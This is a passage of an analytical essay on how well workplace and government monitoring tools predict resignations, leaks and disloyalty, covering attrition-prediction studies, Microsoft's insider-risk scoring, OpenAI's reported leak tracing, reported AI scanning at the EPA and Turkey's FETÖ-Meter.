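3. Train the model on the past. The program compares people who left, say in the previous 12 months, with people who stayed, and learns which combinations of inputs were more common among the leavers.
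4. Choose the score above which the program produces an alert.
5. Test the model on a later period. A developer who trained it on records up to December could score everyone on 1 January, wait until the end of June and count who had left.

The second step is easy to get wrong. *WELD* (2025), a study of facial expressions at work, describes a pilot test with an AUC of 0.99. The researchers had accidentally included data from the days just before people left, when they had already decided to go. With only each person's first 30 active days, the AUC fell to 0.79, and even that figure is uncertain because the test covered 27 people, 14 of whom left. *WELD* warns readers to distrust any AUC near 1 in this field.

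People often change their behaviour once they have decided to leave. *Analysis of Electronic Health Record Use and Clinical Productivity* studied doctors who left their jobs. It excluded each leaver's last three months of data, and its results were still consistent with doctors winding down their practices before leaving. A model that detects this winding down may be accurate, but its alert comes too late for an employer to change the person's mind.

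The final step matters because people's reasons for leaving change. Lewis (2021) pointed out in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that the COVID-19 pandemic had changed those reasons since IBM made its claim. A model trained on people who left in 2018 might have predicted resignations in 2021 poorly, even if it did well on other employees from 2018.

### Results from real personnel records

One of the most informative published tests, *Predicting physician departure with machine learning on EHR use patterns* (Lopez, Li and colleagues, 2023), covers 319 physicians at a large medical network in the northeastern United States over 34 months, during which 44 left. It combined personnel records with logs from the software in which doctors keep patients' records. The logs resemble an activity tracker's data, with measures such as time spent on notes and on the inbox. For each physician and month,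 a model predicted whether the physician would leave voluntarily within six months.

The model had an AUC of 0.82 on physicians who were not in its training data. The test data contained 1,967 monthly records, and in 47 of them (2.4%) the physician left within six months. The model flagged 427 records, including 30 of those 47, so its recall was 64%. Its precision was 7%, or about 13 false alerts for every correct one. That precision is roughly three times what picking records at random would give.

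The paper originally gave the model's accuracy as 97%. *Correction* (Lopez, Li and colleagues, 2024) changed it to 79%. A program that predicted no departures would have scored 97.6% on the same data, so accuracy alone makes a model with some real ability look much worse than a useless one.

The precision of 7% depends on the threshold, which the researchers set by giving equal weight to recall and the false-positive rate, without accounting for how rare departures are. The sample was also small. One departure can account for about six monthly records, so the 47 records probably represent fewer than a dozen people. The researchers held back some physicians for testing instead of a later period, so they did not test how well the model would predict the following year.

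Other studies report better figures for an easier problem. *Predicting teacher turnover in private universities* (Wang, Liu and Yang, 2025) used satisfaction surveys and personnel records from one Chinese university. Its best model had an AUC of 0.90 and an accuracy of 84%. But 201 of the 428 teachers in the sample, or 47%, had left, because the sample pooled ten years of departures. In 2024 only about 8% of the teachers hired since 2015 left. If the model were right about 84% of leavers and 84% of stayers, its precision would be about 82% in the pooled sample but only 31% in a year like 2024.

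The teachers' surveys also came from different years. The researchers used the last survey before departure for teachers who had left, but the December 2024 survey for everyone still employed. The model could therefore have learned differences between years as well as between leavers and stayers.

Liu and Ge (2025), in *Employee Turnover Prediction*, used public career profiles to predict departures from many firms. Their model accounted for the appeal of competing employers and the effect of colleagues who had already left, on the theory that people are more likely to leave when they see similar colleagues find better jobs. On real career data, it outperformed several of the best existing methods.

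### Studies that use IBM's artificial data

Many papers report results close to Rometty's 95%, but a large number of them test their models on fictional employees from a practice dataset that IBM published. The dataset has 1,470 records, 16.1% of them marked as leavers. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of research data, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) both describe it as fictional.

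IBM's data scientists decided, directly or through a program, how employees who left would differ from those who stayed. A model that does well on the data has recovered the pattern they put in, and nobody knows whether real employees follow that pattern. The dataset also provides no evidence about the tool Rometty described.

Researchers do not always make this clear. In *Explainable attrition risk scoring for managerial retention decisions in human resource analytics*, Pavithran and Vadivel (2026) use 1,470 records with the same fields and describe one column as the number of years the employee has been with IBM. They report an accuracy of about 96% and an AUC of 0.97. They also added synthetic leavers by blending existing ones. Some of their test scores come from this enlarged data, where a model may do well because it was trained on the records used to create the test cases.

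Their review of earlier work lists two studies of IBM's data with an accuracy of about 87%. A program that predicted nobody would leave would have scored 84%. The review also includes studies of real companies. One, covering more than 8,000 employees in financial services, reached 61% to 67% over a three-month window, and another, at a multinational, reached 64.6%. These figures are hard to compare without knowing what share of employees left, but they are far below the results on artificial data.

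| Study | Records | Share of leavers | AUC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopez and colleagues | Real | 2.4% | 0.82 | 7% |
| Wang and colleagues | Real | 47% | 0.90 | – |
| Pavithran and Vadivel | Artificial | 16% | 0.97 | 93% |
| Ma and colleagues | Artificial | 16% | – | 91% |

The last row is a test of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5. In *Can Large Language Model Predict Employee Attrition?*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained it on IBM's records and reported a precision of 91% and a recall of 94%, better than any of the older methods they tried. They credit the model with detecting "subtle linguistic cues", but the dataset contains no messages, only entries such as job titles, salaries and satisfaction ratings.

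Newer models can also answer such questions without special training. In one example, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 whether a married saleswoman in her thirties, with a low salary and less than two years at her company, was likely to leave soon. Both said yes. GPT-5.2 gave her short time at the company as the main reason, while Sonnet 4.5 emphasised her low pay for her age and education. The paper tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's other answers, not whether the woman would leave.

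Neither paper tests whether a language model could predict resignations better by understanding what employees write. To test this, researchers would have to give a current model employees' real messages and compare its predictions with a simpler model's for the same staff.

### Whether the language of emails predicts departure

*Enculturation Trajectories* (Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) analysed 10.24 million internal emails that 601 employees of a mid-sized American technology company exchanged between 2009 and 2014. The company's records showed which employees had left and whether they had chosen to.

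The researchers did not look for complaints or mentions of other jobs. They measured how closely each person's style matched that of the colleagues they wrote to. A program sorted words into 64 categories, such as pronouns, negations and swear words. For each month it compared the mix of categories in the emails a person sent (O) with the mix in those they received (I), using these formulas:

fit = −log JS

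JS = ½ KL(O, M) + ½ KL(I, M)

M is the average of the two mixes. KL measures how far a mix is from M. For each category, the program divides the category's share of the mix by its share of M, takes the base-2 logarithm, and multiplies that by the category's share of the mix. It then adds up the results. JS is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common.

Consider a simplified case with only two word categories, pronouns and everything else. If pronouns make up 14% of a newcomer's words and 8% of the words colleagues send her, JS is about 0.0067 and her fit, calculated from JS with a natural logarithm, is 5.0. If pronouns later fall to 10% of her words, JS falls to about 0.0009 and her fit rises to 7.0.

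Employees with low fit had an estimated 46% chance of being dismissed within three years, four times that of employees with median fit. Those who adapted their style quickly in their first six months were less likely to lose their jobs.

The same early measures did not clearly predict who would resign. The estimates pointed in the same direction, but with only 56 resignations they could have been due to chance.

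People who resigned did follow a distinctive path on average. Their style moved closer to their colleagues' at first, was closest about halfway through their time at the company, and then drifted away. A manager would have trouble using this pattern, though, because the clearest version depends on knowing when each person left. The researchers rescaled everyone's time at the company to run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the month of departure. If someone's style starts to drift away in month 12 and she leaves in month 24, the decline begins at 0.5, but nobody knows in month 12 that she is halfway through.

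The researchers also plotted fit against ordinary months and found a similar rise and fall, with more uncertainty in later months as people left the sample. These are group averages, so an employer who wanted to use the decline as an alert would need to know how many people whose fit fell went on to resign and how many stayed.

A later paper from the same research programme, *Two-Sided Cultural Fit*, links people's decisions to stay or resign with whether they share the organisation's values, and links writing like their colleagues with how well they understand its norms. A single measure of fit can confuse sharing values with understanding norms. If the paper is right, a perceptive employee who no longer believes in the company could keep writing like her colleagues until she resigns.

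### Sangfor and the search for job hunters

Employers can identify people who may leave more directly by monitoring them for signs of a job search. In February 2022 a user of Maimai, a Chinese professional networking app, said his employer had fired him after its monitoring system showed that he was applying elsewhere. The Star (2022) reported that the system came from Shenzhen-listed Sangfor Technologies and tracked visits to recruitment sites and emails with job applications.

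Sangfor had registered a patent for the underlying technology in 2018, according to The China Project's *Chinese tech workers outraged by surveillance tool that flags employees*. The product, which Sangfor called a "behavioral perception system", used employees' browsing and conversations with coworkers to calculate each person's risk of resigning. It also flagged words and phrases critical of the employer in emails and chats.

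A job application is much stronger evidence that an employee will leave than a long commute or a late promotion, but the application may fail or the current employer may offer a raise. Wanting to leave is weaker evidence than applying. Wang and colleagues cite research in which 33.5% of teachers at private Chinese universities were inclined to leave, while annual turnover reached 10% at most in the cases they mention. On those figures, a program that correctly identified every teacher who wanted to leave, and predicted that they all would within a year, would be right about fewer than a third of them.

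Employees who know about the tool can also easily avoid it by searching for jobs at home on a personal phone. The employer would then mainly flag people who were careless or had nothing to hide, such as someone who opened a recruitment site to check what their own job should pay.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

In an example Gherson gave, IBM's program flagged a software engineer who had been promoted more slowly than three women from her university course who worked elsewhere in the company. IBM gave her more mentoring and more demanding assignments, and she stayed.

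When an employee stays after an alert, her record doesn't show whether IBM changed her mind or she would have stayed anyway. Counting her as a false alert may make the tool look less accurate than it is. But if IBM counts everyone who stays as a success, every alert will count as correct, whether the employee stays or leaves.

An alert can also help cause the departure it predicts, which makes it seem accurate. Poitevin told SHRM that a manager who has seen an employee's score "can never un-know that information". Ben Eubanks, an analyst at another research firm, warned that managers may not offer training to people they expect to lose, even though lack of opportunity is one reason people leave. Other experts warned that managers may resent the employee, try to fire them, or raise the subject so clumsily that the employee leaves.

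Suppose a program flags 100 people, 40 of whom would resign if nobody acted on the alerts.

| What managers do | People who leave | Apparent precision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 40% |
| Persuade 25 of the 40 to stay | 15 | 15% |
| Drive out 20 of the other 60 | 60 | 60% |

The program is equally accurate in every row, but it appears most accurate where managers do the most harm. An employer may also treat different groups of staff differently at the same time. IBM urged managers to offer raises, recognition or promotions to people with rare skills, but managers did not necessarily do the same for low performers. The tool could then seem more accurate for staff the company made no effort to keep.

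An employer can solve both problems by hiding some of the alerts. If the program flags 200 people, the company can choose 100 at random and tell nobody about them. The share of that group who leave is the program's real precision, and the difference between the two groups' departure rates is the effect of telling managers.

The same experiment would be a good test of claims about savings. IBM could know that it had saved $300 million only if it knew how many people would have left without its help. CPA Practice Advisor's *How Employers Use AI to Predict Who’s About to Quit* (2025) cites human resources analytics firms' claim that organisations using predictive AI reduce departures by 20% to 30%. Without a comparison group, there is no way to tell whether part of such a fall came from a weaker job market, in which fewer people resign anyway.

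A simpler precaution is to withhold individual scores from managers. Culture Amp, a company that runs staff surveys, told SHRM that it typically reports results only for groups of 15 or more. That protects individuals from a suspicious manager, but the employer can still see which teams are likely to lose people.

### Why resignation is easier to measure

Despite these problems, resignation is the best-measured way people withdraw cooperation from an organisation. A resignation has a date, so a researcher can check whether it fell within the six months after a prediction. Personnel departments record it because they have to stop paying the person. Resignations are also common. Liu and Ge cite official figures that put total US turnover, which includes dismissals, at 27.9% in 2019. If even a tenth of IBM's 350,000 employees resigned in a year, the company would have 35,000 cases to learn from.

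Outsiders can see many resignations too, because people update their public career profiles when they change jobs. This let Liu and Ge study many firms without any employer's help. Most other forms of withdrawal, such as an official quietly deciding not to carry out an order, leave no such record.

The records are less reliable about why people left. Lopez and colleagues could exclude physicians whom the network had dismissed, but they had no data on the specific reasons for the other departures. Someone who resigned because a manager had made the job unbearable would count as a voluntary leaver, just like someone who had found a better job.

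## Searching messages for leakers and critics: OpenAI and the US Environmental Protection Agency

An employer may never learn who gave a document to a journalist, whereas it always knows who resigned. Before a leak, software can score staff by how likely they seem to take or share confidential files. After one, it can look for people who knew what the journalist reported. Tracing a leak is easier than predicting one, as with the polygraph, because the investigator already knows what happened.

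Microsoft sells software that scores staff before any leak occurs. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reportedly uses its own model to trace leaks. In 2025, managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) warned staff that AI was searching their messages for criticism of the president, whether or not they had leaked anything.

### Scoring staff before a leak

Microsoft's Purview Insider Risk Management looks for employees who may steal or leak data. It can draw on the records of email, chats and shared files that Microsoft's office software already keeps. Customers start from ready-made templates, which Microsoft's *Insider risk management policy templates* describes. The template for data theft by departing staff works roughly like this:

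1. The personnel department's system sends the program each employee's resignation or termination date. The program doesn't score anyone under this template until it has such a date, or learns that the employer has deleted the person's account.
2. It then counts actions such as downloading files from shared storage, printing them and copying them to a personal cloud account.
3. It converts the counts into a risk score. In an example of custom thresholds from Microsoft, 10 to 19 events in a day tend to produce a low-severity alert, 20 to 29 a medium one and 30 or more a high one.
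4. It can raise the score if the activity is unusual for that person, if they have broken the rules before, or if they are senior or handle a lot of sensitive material. Another check compares a person's total over 30 days with that of colleagues in similar jobs, so a salesperson who emails clients all day need not stand out.
5. An analyst reads the alert and either opens a case or dismisses it. The program replaces employees' names with pseudonyms by default. According to Microsoft's *Investigate insider risk management activities*, an analyst can dismiss up to 400 alerts at once.

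In another template, possible signs of resentment, such as a poor performance review, a demotion or a threatening message, can lead the program to start scoring someone. Microsoft calls the personnel data it uses here "disgruntlement indicators". Customers can also add models that search messages for emotional outbursts, an inability to take criticism or trouble working with a team. Microsoft reasons that such behaviour can precede sabotage or leaks, but acknowledges in *Insider Risk Management* that most people do not respond maliciously to setbacks at work.

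This part of the product is the closest to loyalty monitoring, because it treats a grievance as a reason to examine what someone does with files.

Waiting for a trigger such as a resignation raises the base rate. Suppose that 100 of a company's 10,000 employees have resigned. Five of them are taking confidential files, and so are five of the other 9,900. The program flags 80% of the people who take files and 5% of those who don't.

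| Who the program scores | Correct alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 who have resigned | 4 | about 5 | 46% |
| All 10,000 employees | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

The narrower search is far more precise, but it misses half of the people taking files. It would also miss an official who plans to stay in his job and leaks because he objects to a policy.

Alerts based on the number of files downloaded can also miss leaks. With the thresholds in Microsoft's example, an employee who downloads a single memo and gives it to a reporter would probably set off no alert, while one who downloads 30 files for her successor on her last day would probably set off a high-severity alert.

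Microsoft explains in detail how to choose thresholds, but its guides to the templates and indicators give no precision, recall or false-positive rate. Customers instead get an estimate of how many employees exceeded the chosen thresholds in the previous ten days, which helps a security team match the number of alerts to the time it has to review them.

At the end of 2025, Microsoft (2025) made generally available an AI agent that sorts the alerts. In a Microsoft demonstration, the agent cut a queue of 200 alerts to 40 that needed attention. As with the bank that cut its alerts by 98%, the reduction alone doesn't show whether any of the other 160 were real thefts.

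Governments can buy this software too. In a product roadmap, Microsoft (2023) listed one of its scoring features for the separate cloud services it runs for US government customers, including the Defense Department. The entry does not show which agencies have switched it on or what they use it to look for.

### How OpenAI reportedly traces a leak

In *Source*, a February 2026 report for the technology news site The Information, Palazzolo wrote that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to catch leakers. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, when an article about the company's internal affairs appears, the security team gives the text to the model, which can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. The model looks for files or channels containing the same information and shows who had access to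 them.

The account rests on one anonymous source, and it is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

The method is plausible because language models can match passages by meaning, and journalists often paraphrase what they learn. If an internal document gives a launch date as "the week of 9 March" and an article says "early spring", a search for matching words would find nothing, but a model could recognise that the two passages may refer to the same plan. There are also many messages to search. *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI* (Palazzolo) cites former employees who said that everyone at the company, which then had 3,000 people, constantly used Slack to discuss their work.

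Little is known about what makes this version of ChatGPT special. The Decoder suggests that it may resemble an internal tool that OpenAI's engineers had just described. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) presents that tool as an aid to ordinary data analysis, so the connection is a guess. If the guess is right, tracing leaks requires little special technology. Any company with an AI assistant that can search its documents and messages, and a record of who can open them, already has most of what it needs.

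### Narrowing 400 suspects to four

Suppose an article about a delayed product contains three facts the company has not made public. For each fact, the model finds one place where it appears, and the security team narrows its list of possible leakers to people who had access to every place found so far.

| Fact in the article | Where the model finds it | People with access | People left on the list |
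|---|---|---|---|
| The product's budget | A planning document | 400 | 400 |
| The new launch date | A Slack channel | 150 | 60 |
| A remark by the chief executive | Notes of a meeting | 40 | 9 |

Access logs then show that only four of the nine opened the notes before the article appeared.

The search has removed 99% of the suspects, leaving four. But if there was one leaker, at least three of the four are innocent, and the leaker may not be among them. Someone who attended the meeting may have repeated the remark to a colleague who never opened the notes, and who then leaked it. If the investigators think there is an 80% chance that the leaker is one of the four, and have no other evidence to tell them apart, each is only 20% likely to be guilty, which is enough to justify questioning them but not firing any of them.

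The method also assumes that one person supplied all three facts. If one employee told the journalist about the budget and another passed on the remark, each might be missing from at least one of the three lists, in which case all four suspects could be innocent.

Further leaks can help narrow the list, since a person who had access to the material in five unrelated leaks looks more suspicious than someone with access in only one. But an executive's assistant or a system administrator can open almost everything and would stay on the list every time, so the search will tend to cast suspicion on the people with the widest access, however loyal they are.

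OpenAI has not published how often the list includes the real source or how many innocent people it includes. It could measure both with staged leaks, in which volunteers pass facts to a colleague who writes a mock article, or with tests in an artificial company. Real leaks are much harder to learn from because the source may stay unknown.

### The warnings at the Environmental Protection Agency

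In April 2025, Reuters' *Musk's DOGE using AI to snoop on federal workers, sources say* described a search with a much vaguer target than the source of an article. Elon Musk then led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team cutting jobs and spending across the US government. Two people told Reuters that Trump appointees at the EPA had told managers that DOGE was using AI to monitor staff. It was supposedly searching Microsoft Teams and other software for language hostile to Trump or Musk, and looking for people whose work did not fit the administration's mission. A third source had also heard about the search for hostile language. One manager reportedly told staff, "Be careful what you say, what you type and what you do."

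Reuters could not confirm that anyone was using AI in this way, or establish how DOGE used Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's AI company, although one source said the team relied on it heavily. Some later coverage left out these caveats. The Daily Beast's *DOGE Goons Using Musk's AI to Loyalty Test Neutral Civil Servants* described Grok as the tool for finding disloyal staff, which Reuters had not reported. *Musk's DOGE reportedly deploys AI to monitor federal workers for anti-Trump sentiment* (Ivanova, 2025) said Reuters had reported that the technology was already in use at the EPA.

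After the story appeared, the EPA told Reuters that it was "looking at AI to better optimize agency functions" but was not using it "as it makes personnel decisions in concert with DOGE", which did not directly answer the question about surveillance. The agency went further in a statement to The Daily Beast, calling the report "categorically false" and denying that it monitored or transcribed "phone calls, meetings, or calendar entries". That list omits emails and written chats, which are the easiest material for a language model to search.

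Berg and Gedeon report a similar account in *Federal Workers Fear Musk's 'Efficiency' Agency Is Using AI to Spy*, an investigation for the Guardian and Crooked Media. An EPA employee told them that managers had warned staff at a meeting that DOGE was scanning the agency's communications for statements against Trump, Musk or DOGE. They also saw an email in which a manager at an association of state water officials claimed that an AI tool was analysing all calls and online meetings with the EPA. The manager mentioned an AI notetaker among the participants in one meeting, but did not know whether DOGE or the EPA was doing the analysis.

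The notetaker is weak evidence of surveillance because an ordinary one would look the same to the people in the meeting. Just Security's *What U.S. Federal Employees Should Know About Workplace Surveillance* points out that common meeting software includes AI assistants that take notes continuously.

Together, the accounts make it likely that managers warned staff. They are much weaker evidence that the system existed, because the managers seem to have been repeating what someone else had told them. The appointees could have been describing a working program or a plan, or they could have been bluffing.

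### What the records requests have produced

Several organisations have tried to find out which it was by requesting records under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. American Oversight (2025), a watchdog group, sent requests to the EPA, DOGE and another agency the day after the Reuters story. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, sent requests to the EPA, DOGE and the Department of Veterans Affairs within a month.

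Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER), which supports government staff who work on the environment, made the most specific requests. In March 2026, it asked the EPA for any lists of keywords that set off alerts, any settings for analysing the mood of messages, and any reports that scored employees on "ideological neutrality" or "agency alignment" (PEER, 2026). Documents like these would settle whether the EPA had such a system, and a list of keywords would also show whether it was a crude word search or something more capable.

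PEER said when it filed those requests that the EPA had not explained in detail how it had set up its AI systems, or whether it used them in decisions about staff. Eleven months after the Reuters story, the only public evidence was still warnings and denials.

Such requests can take a long time. In a separate lawsuit, PEER (2026) complained that the EPA had not answered a request from March 2025. The answer was more than nine months overdue. The request sought evidence for a claim that Trump attributed to the EPA's administrator, that many of the agency's employees were "obstructionists". DOGE may also have left fewer records than a normal agency. A source told Reuters that the team used Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. That spring, a court ordered DOGE to preserve records that American Oversight had requested earlier.

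The EPA did act against critics in 2025, but it didn't need AI to find them. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Puts 139 Employees on Leave Who Criticized Leadership* (2025) reports that the agency suspended 139 employees in July after they signed their names to a letter accusing it of promoting misinformation. A spokeswoman cited a "zero-tolerance policy" for officials who unlawfully undermine the administration's agenda.

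### The difference between finding leakers and finding critics

The search at OpenAI and the one managers described at the EPA could use much the same technology with different instructions. Banks made a similar change when they began looking for a bad workplace culture as well as market abuse. The Dissenter's *Elon Musk's DOGE Reportedly Installed AI To Root Out 'Disloyal' Government Employees* notes that AI installed to find disloyal staff could easily identify journalists' sources.

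Neither organisation has published an error rate, but their errors would be of different kinds. An employee either leaked or did not, even if the company never finds out which, but whether a message is hostile is partly a matter of opinion. Most readers would agree that an insult to the president is hostile, but an EPA scientist who writes that a new rule will increase pollution may be criticising the administration or simply doing her job.

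Even perfect detection of criticism would be a poor way to find officials who would resist an order. Suppose that 3,000 of 10,000 officials have criticised the president in a work message, and that 30 of those 3,000 would obstruct an order. A program that identified the critics perfectly would list all 3,000, though 99% of them would obey. It would also miss anyone who planned to obstruct the order but had never complained in writing.

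This matters less to a ruler who only wants to punish criticism, because the message itself is the offence and the program does not need to predict anything. Current models can probably identify open criticism quite well, given how reliably some of them recognise even sarcasm.

### Deterrence by belief in monitoring

A warning can change what people write even if nobody is reading. CNN (2025) interviewed more than a dozen federal employees in February 2025, two months before the Reuters story, when rumours about DOGE were already spreading. CNN could not tell whether the government had changed how it monitored staff, and the General Services Administration, which handles procurement, had even stated that it had no plans to surveil its employees.

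Many of the people CNN spoke to had changed their habits anyway. "Does the truth matter, if everyone believes it?" one federal worker asked. One person in Nevada avoided words that a language model might pick out of Teams messages. An employee of the Department of Veterans Affairs walked to the far side of the office, away from the computer, before saying anything critical. Scientists at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped taking meeting notes in Google Docs. Their leaders urged them to write offline and then post a version without terms such as "climate change".

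These interviews cannot show how common such caution was, because reporters heard from people who were worried enough to talk. Those people also feared losing their jobs in the mass layoffs, with or without surveillance. The 139 EPA employees still spoke out, signing their letter less than three months after the reported warnings.

Still, the examples fit the National Research Council's point that a polygraph can deter people who believe in it even if it has no validity. Spreading a rumour costs almost no money, and an official denial may not stop it. A ruler who wants to keep dissenters from finding one another could partly succeed without buying any software.

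He would also lose information as a result. Berg and Gedeon report that the acting administrator of the US Agency for International Development suddenly appeared in a private group chat of more than 40 contractors. A former employee said that everyone moved to Signal or WhatsApp. As at the banks, the software has fewer messages to search when people switch to unrecorded apps. The scientists' cleaned-up notes also leave their agency with a worse record of its own work.

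News of OpenAI's search may discourage leaks in the same way, whether or not the search has ever found a leaker. But unless the company wanted the story to come out, the search has evidently not stopped all leaks, because The Information learned about it from an anonymous source.

### Leak investigations and whistleblowers

Organisations have good reasons to investigate leaks. A hospital must protect patients' records, and an AI company holds secrets that competitors and foreign governments want. Digital Trends, citing the New York Times, reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and that a former employee, Leopold Aschenbrenner, had warned that the company's systems could be open to Chinese intelligence. CNN notes that many US government programmes to detect insider threats grew under President Obama, after the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked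 government secrets.

A careful search can also protect staff. In the example of the delayed product, it gives the company a reason to stop suspecting 396 people. But if a journalist's information came from an outsider who broke in, as the hacker did, every employee on the access lists would be innocent.

A program that matches articles to documents would trace an employee who exposed a hidden safety problem just as readily as one who gave away a launch date. Aschenbrenner's case shows that outsiders can struggle to tell a security measure from retaliation. OpenAI dismissed him after he raised his concerns about security, but a spokesperson told the New York Times that his memo had nothing to do with it.

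American public employees have some legal protection. Sarah Block, an employment lawyer, told Ivanova that agencies may not discriminate against staff for partisan political reasons. She thought the government may always have been able to read employees' emails, but that agencies had not been doing so. The Constitution also protects some of what public employees say. Under a test from *Pickering*, a 1968 Supreme Court case, courts weigh an employee's interest in speaking about public matters against the government's interest in running its services.

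The protection often comes late. In PEER's *Blockbuster New Documents Show EPA Employees Should Never Have Been Fired* (2026), a lawyer for several dismissed EPA employees argued that the agency could have resolved the free-speech question without disciplining anyone but chose to retaliate. If she is right, the law did not prevent retaliatory dismissals, and the employees had to fight them afterwards.

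Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report wrongdoing. Just Security notes that Trump fired more than a dozen inspectors general, who normally receive complaints about wrongdoing inside agencies, and says more people may leak to social media as a result. A government that removes this official channel and then searches for leakers will catch people who might have reported through it.

An employer can reduce the danger by requiring someone outside management to approve each search, and by excluding messages to lawyers, regulators and inspectors general. It can also keep a record of who searched for what. Microsoft's product includes an audit log that allows independent review of its users' activity. But the customer decides who reads the log, and in a government looking for critics, that person may work for whoever ordered the search.

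## How far workplace results carry over to officials

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to use workplace monitoring as evidence of how well a government could monitor its officials' loyalty. The closest work, *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026), proposes to track governments' use of AI indirectly, by measuring traces of language-model writing in their public documents. This could reveal that a ministry's staff use a chatbot, but not whether the ministry monitors them with one. Secrecy hinders more direct methods, and so do government contracts, which, as Forethought points out, often require AI companies to retain no data.

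*Suspect AI* (2020) describes how promoters of vibraimage, an emotion-recognition technology, suggested using it to test people's loyalty to a state, a society or a company. They assumed that one test could measure loyalty to both an employer and a state, and thought it might one day be part of getting a visa. The paper notes that their claims to predict behaviour are difficult to verify.

The comparison between employers and governments therefore has to rest on reasoning from separate cases, and nobody has tested it directly.

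### The cases side by side

| Tool | What does it detect? | Does anyone learn the truth? | Do people have reason to hide? | What does an alert lead to? | What can outsiders check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity trackers | Keyboard and mouse use | Sometimes, if the employer records output | Some, and faking is easy | Questions, sometimes dismissal | Several independent studies |
| Aware's mood scores | Tone of a group's messages | Rarely | Some | Managers' attention | Tests of similar software only |
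| Whole Foods map | Risk of a union drive | Yes, if workers request an election | Yes, at first | Resources for the store | Some inputs, no scores |
| Bank surveillance | Signs of market abuse | Only for alerts that people review | Yes | Review, sometimes a report to the regulator | Surveys, but no recall |
| Flight-risk scores | Future resignation | Yes | A little | A raise, or suspicion | Academic studies |
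| Microsoft's risk scores | Unusual handling of files | Sometimes, after an investigation | Yes | An investigation | The method, but no error rates |
| OpenAI's reported leak search | Possible sources of a known leak | Sometimes | Yes | Probably questioning | One anonymous account |
| Reported EPA search | Criticism of the president | Partly a matter of opinion | Yes | Unclear | Warnings and denials |
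| Loyalty monitoring | Future refusal, leak or plot | Rarely | Very strong reason | Dismissal, prison or worse | Almost nothing |

The tools with the best evidence are the least like loyalty monitoring. People resign openly, whereas traders who manipulate prices and employees who leak try to stay hidden, so an AUC of 0.82 for predicting doctors' resignations can't substitute for the missing figure on detecting conspirators.

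Union drives are a partial exception, because organisers who start in secret eventually have to request an election. If Whole Foods released its scores, they could provide the closest workplace test of a prediction about people acting together in secret.

General screening also lacks a clear definition of a true case. Fienberg's committee noted that when a polygraph examiner asks whether someone has ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person, both may be unsure what counts as a truthful answer. Software that screens for general disloyalty has the same problem, because somebody has to decide whether, for example, a joke about the minister counts as disloyal.

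### What governments can do that employers cannot

Workplace results may understate what a government could do, because a government can ignore limits that bind employers. One example is Turkey's FETÖ-Meter, a loyalty score for military officers. *Algorithmic persecution in Turkey's post-coup crackdown* (Turkut and Yıldız, 2021) describes it as a spreadsheet algorithm that Rear Admiral Cihat Yaycı designed to find secret followers of the Gülen movement, the religious organisation that the government blames for the attempted coup of July 2016. The ten dismissed officers interviewed for the paper had reasons to condemn the system, but the list of criteria comes from a pro-government journalist, and Yaycı confirmed that it was authentic.

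The law restrains many employers. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023) notes that the data protection authorities of Norway and Portugal outlawed monitoring remote workers. Turkey also has a data protection law, and its constitution protects personal data. According to Turkut and Yıldız, its navy nevertheless collected sensitive data on at least 810,000 people on a commander's order, without any legal basis.

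An employer also sees little of its staff's private lives. Yaycı's office obtained data from 16 ministries and 25 other public bodies, including 19 million lines of banking records, and processed call and internet records for about a million phone numbers. Officers received points for marrying after a very short engagement, for divorcing in 2015 or 2016, or for having a relative with an account at a bank linked to the movement.

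Governments can supplement monitoring with informers and interrogation. In the FETÖ-Meter, a report from the intelligence agency, the police or financial investigators could add as many as three points, enough for dismissal on its own. An informer may hear a remark at dinner that the speaker would never put in a message. Interrogators can press a suspect for other names, although this evidence may be worthless because a person under torture may name anyone. Turkut and Yıldız's interviewees described widespread torture.

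Some rulers also tolerate errors that would ruin a commercial product. In *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents*, Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2011) modelled a dictator who has poor information about his enemies. They found that he will knowingly imprison and kill people who are not enemies, and compared this prediction with records of Stalin's three major repressions. Such a ruler might punish everyone on a list in which 98% of the names were wrong, which a company could hardly do.

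Much of the workplace evidence comes from old technology. Many banks still relied on fixed word lists, and most of the resignation studies used methods older than current language models. A government that used one of the best models of 2026 to read its officials' messages might do considerably better, but nobody has published a test of this.

### More data did not make the Turkish score reliable

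These advantages give a government more material and more freedom to act on it, but the government may still identify the wrong people. The FETÖ-Meter's rules called for monitoring anyone with less than one point, a thorough investigation starting at one point, suspension or dismissal starting at two, and certain dismissal starting at three. Many of the criteria had no direct connection to the movement.

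Consider an outstanding officer who receives the maximum for each of these achievements:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| High marks at military school | 0.2 |
| Early promotion | 0.3 |
| High evaluations from superiors | 0.6 |
| Service as an aide to a senior commander | 0.4 |
| A NATO post | 0.3 |
| Study at the academy for general staff officers | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.5 |

If the score is a simple sum of the points, this officer could lose his job with no known link to the movement. Even if the movement had helped its members get ahead, as the designers presumably believed, the criteria would also flag officers who had got ahead by being good at their jobs.

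Evidence that looked much stronger also proved unreliable. Using or downloading ByLock, an encrypted messaging app that prosecutors associated with the movement, counted for four points. DW's *Turkey to review over 10,000 arrested coup suspects* (2017) reports that prosecutors later found another app had redirected 11,480 phone users to ByLock without their knowledge. Turkey had detained about 23,000 people partly because of the app, and nearly half of their cases were to be reviewed.

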